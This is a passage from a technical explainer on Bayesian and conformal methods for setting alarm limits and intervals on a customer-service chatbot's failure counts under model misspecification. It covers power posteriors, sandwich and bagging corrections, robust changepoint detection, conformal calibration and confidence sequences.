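Most importantly for an alarm, w has little effect on predictions. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the sample is moderately large, predictions are nearly the same for any w in a fixed range. The posterior is narrow by then, so almost all the predicted spread comes from the model's noise, which w does not change. The table shows three models applied to the chatbot with promotions.

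| Model | Counts treated as normal | Fault-free days outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4 to 16 | 19% |
| Constant rate with w = 0.37 | 4 to 17 | 16% |
| Beta-binomial | 2 to 20 | 2.9% |

A team that wanted better alarm limits and changed only w would have repaired the wrong interval.

### Sandwich corrections and bagging

The team can replace the posterior's variance with the sandwich covariance from the same theorem instead of choosing one w. This corrects each parameter separately, which, as Jewson notes, a single w cannot do in general.

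Hoff and Wakefield built a posterior on this idea. In their regression with uneven scatter, the correction raised coverage from 68% to between 93% and 94% with 500 observations. With ten observations, plugging in an estimate of D gave coverage of 65% to 69%. Averaging over the uncertainty in D raised this to 87%, or to 95% with weak but accurate prior information about the slope.

The chatbot team's ten-day reference period also contains only ten observations, because each day counts as one. An average is easier to estimate than a slope, so the plug-in interval would cover the true rate about 92% of the time if daily counts were roughly normal. Multiplying the standard error by 2.26, the value from a *t*-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96 would raise the coverage to about 95%.

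Bagging reaches a similar result by brute force. The analyst fits the model to many resampled datasets and averages the posteriors. Each posterior has the width the model believes in, and their centres scatter by about as much as the estimate really varies, so the average contains both variances. If c is the size of each resampled dataset relative to the original, then

bagged variance = (model variance + sandwich variance) / c

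With c = 1, the bagged variance for the chatbot is 3.7 times the model's variance. The right multiple is 2.7, so a 95% interval would cover the true rate about 98% of the time. If the model were correct, bagging with c = 1 would double the variance unnecessarily. Fan and colleagues give a rule for choosing c from the ordinary and bagged variances. For the chatbot, the rule gives c = 1.37, so each resampled dataset should contain about 14 days drawn from the original ten.

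Bagging requires a lot of computation because it fits the model to each resampled dataset. Fan and colleagues reduce the computation by using variational Bayes, a fast approximation that typically understates uncertainty, for each fit. In a two-parameter example, ordinary variational Bayes ignored the correlation between the parameters, but bagging recovered it once there were about 30 resampled datasets.

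Fan and colleagues also trained neural networks on six artificial regression problems in which the model assumed normal errors but the real errors had heavier tails. The 95% predictive intervals contained 92.9% to 93.8% of outcomes without bagging and 94.6% to 95.7% with it. The gain is small, and they measured coverage on the original data rather than on new data. For the constant-rate chatbot, bagging would improve the alarm limits as little as w does.

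The reason is that all these posteriors still settle on a single rate as data accumulate. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that stays spread over several rates when the model is wrong. This posterior is the distribution over parameter values whose averaged prediction scores best, after a penalty for departing from the prior. Given daily counts from the chatbot with promotions, it should put about half its weight near 3% and half near 7%, which would give the right predictive spread without anyone modelling promotions. It has no simple rule for adding a new day's data, so the team would have to recalculate it each time with a sampling algorithm.

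### Losses that resist outliers

Jewson pointed out that the log-likelihood penalty for an improbable observation has no upper limit. A changepoint detector therefore tends to treat a single outlier as the start of a new run. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) replaces the log-likelihood with a loss that compares the slopes of the model's log-density and the data's. The loss is multiplied by a weight that shrinks for extreme values, which provably limits how much a single observation can change the posterior. For many common models the updates remain simple algebra, and on one-dimensional data the detector ran as fast as the standard one.

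They tested both detectors on ten simulated series, each with 600 observations, six real changes and 2% outliers:

| Detector | Declared changes that were real | Real changes detected | Average delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 91% | 88% | 1.6 |
| Standard | 60% | 83% | 1.05 |

The robust detector's main advantage is that it flags fewer false changes. Altamirano and colleagues write that robustness caused no delay, but the average delay was slightly longer, and ten series are too few to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

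On 23 April 2013, someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted false news of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard detector flagged three changes that day, and the robust one flagged none. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, both detected the lasting fall in Bitcoin and in FTX's own token.

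The robust loss also needs a learning rate. Altamirano and colleagues set it so that the robust posterior matches the ordinary one on the first observations, which assumes the series starts without outliers. They also set one constant using the entire series, which a live monitor does not have, though they report that the choice made little difference.

The method was built for continuous measurements, so it suits the chatbot's response times better than its failure counts. A robust estimate of the typical response time would probably stay near 2 seconds, instead of the 2.58 seconds that rare minute-long replies produced earlier. But those slow replies may be the fault the team wants to find, so the team should also count extreme values when it uses a robust detector.

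### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, sets limits from past results and does not need a correct model of the noise. Suppose the team has counts from 99 fault-free days. It sorts them and raises an alarm when today's count is higher than the 95th smallest. If today is an ordinary day like the others, its count is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 5%. In general, with n past days and a target false-alarm rate α,

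limit = the k-th smallest past count, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For the chatbot with promotions, the limit would usually be about 19 failures, even though the method was given no information about promotions. The team can also apply the rule to forecast errors, so that a model handles trends and weekly patterns while the calibration corrects the band's width.

The guarantee assumes that the days, including today, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. Drift or a run of promotion days breaks this assumption.

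Even when the assumption holds, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average. An alarm that fires above 19 failures would go off on about 7% of promotion days and almost never on other days. The rate also depends on which 99 days the team collected, so once the limit is fixed, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

A stricter limit requires a longer record. A 5% limit requires at least 19 past days, so the ten-day reference period is too short. Keeping a 30-day window at 5% means a daily rate of 0.17%, which would require about 590 past days.

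Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021 for data that drift. After each day, the method changes its target:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (5% − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the value fell outside the limits and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers the target and widens the limits, and each day without a miss narrows them a little. With γ = 0.05, the share of misses over a year will be within 5.5 percentage points of 5% for any sequence of data.

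That guarantee is useful for forecasting but awkward for an alarm. If a fault lasts for months, the limits widen until the faulty days look normal, and the alarm goes back to firing on about 5% of days. The first day of a fault can also stop the alarm from firing for the next three days, because one miss cuts the target from 5% to 0.25%, and 99 past days are too few to set a finite limit that strict. A team can use the adaptive limits to forecast, but it should keep a second set, fixed at the reference period, to detect faults.

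### Confidence sequences

A 95% credible interval makes no promise about how often it will exclude the true rate if the team recalculates it every day. Confidence sequences, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in the 1960s, do. With at least 95% probability, the whole sequence of intervals contains the true rate at every look, however many looks there are. For pass/fail data, one version follows directly from the posterior:

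keep every rate for which p(rate | data) / p(rate) > 0.05

This works because, at the true rate, the inverse ratio p(rate) / p(rate | data) starts at 1 and has an average of 1 at every later look. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, such a quantity has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the point at which the rule would discard the true rate.

With a flat prior, p(rate) is 1 everywhere, so the team keeps the rates whose posterior density exceeds 0.05. For 100 failures in 2,000 answers, this confidence sequence runs from about 3.3% to 7.1%. The credible interval is about half as wide, from 4.1% to 6.0%. The team would need roughly 8,400 answers for the confidence sequence to be as narrow as the credible interval is at 2,000.

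The prior affects the sequence's width but not its guarantee, provided the prior does not rule out the true rate. A flat prior from 0% to 20% would narrow the sequence to about 3.5%–6.8%.

The sequence can be slow to detect a change because it pools all the data since it began. If the failure rate doubled from 5% to 10% on the day the sequence started, the sequence would typically exclude 5% on the second day. If the rate doubled after 90 days at 5%, this would take about two weeks. Restarting the sequence more often shortens the delay, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of error.

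This version also assumes that answers are independent and share one constant rate. For the chatbot with promotions, it would be too narrow for the same reason as the credible interval, so the team should correct the model first.

### What the corrections cannot restore

A better noise model, a lower w, a sandwich or bagged posterior, and a robust loss all change the width of an interval or the influence of unusual data, but none of them adds information that isn't in the sample.

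The chatbot's true failure rate is 6%, but its checked answers show 5% because customers who get bad answers sometimes leave before the system saves the conversation. With 20,000 checked answers, the interval extends 0.3 points either side of 5%. A w of about 0.09 would widen it enough to reach 6%, but nothing in the data indicates that value. The bootstrap resamples only the answers that reached the checkers, and because those answers are consistent with one another, it leaves w near 1.

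The automated checker has the same problem. Correcting the width of the interval for the share of answers it flags still leaves every failure rate from 1.1% to 11.9% possible. Conformal limits and confidence sequences do not help either, because they apply to the flagged share and not to the failure rate. The team has to have people label a random sample of all answers, or report the whole range.

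### Improving the model or adjusting the result

Jewson accepts that a better model would remove many of these problems. For the chatbot, a better model also gives the team correct limits for daily counts and more sensitive alarms, which an adjustment cannot provide. Lowering w to 0.37 gives a reasonable interval for the average but doesn't show the team why the adjustment was needed.

One reason to adjust the posterior is that building a better model can be difficult. Wu and Martin argue that a model flexible enough to rule out misspecification is unnecessary when the question concerns one simple quantity. Hoff and Wakefield add that the larger the model, the harder it is to write down a believable prior. Jewson warns that even very complex models can be wrong, and that they may be slow to compute and hard to interpret. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational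 Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a failed predictive check may also give the team little idea of what to change. An alternative posterior, by contrast, is available at once.

These arguments are strongest for a summary such as a quarterly average failure rate, where a sandwich interval that treats each day as one unit is quick and adequate. They are weaker for a daily alarm, because the adjustments that correct the interval for an average barely change the limits for tomorrow's count. For the alarm, a beta-binomial needs only one more parameter than the model it replaces, and a team can use conformal limits while it looks for the cause of the extra variation.
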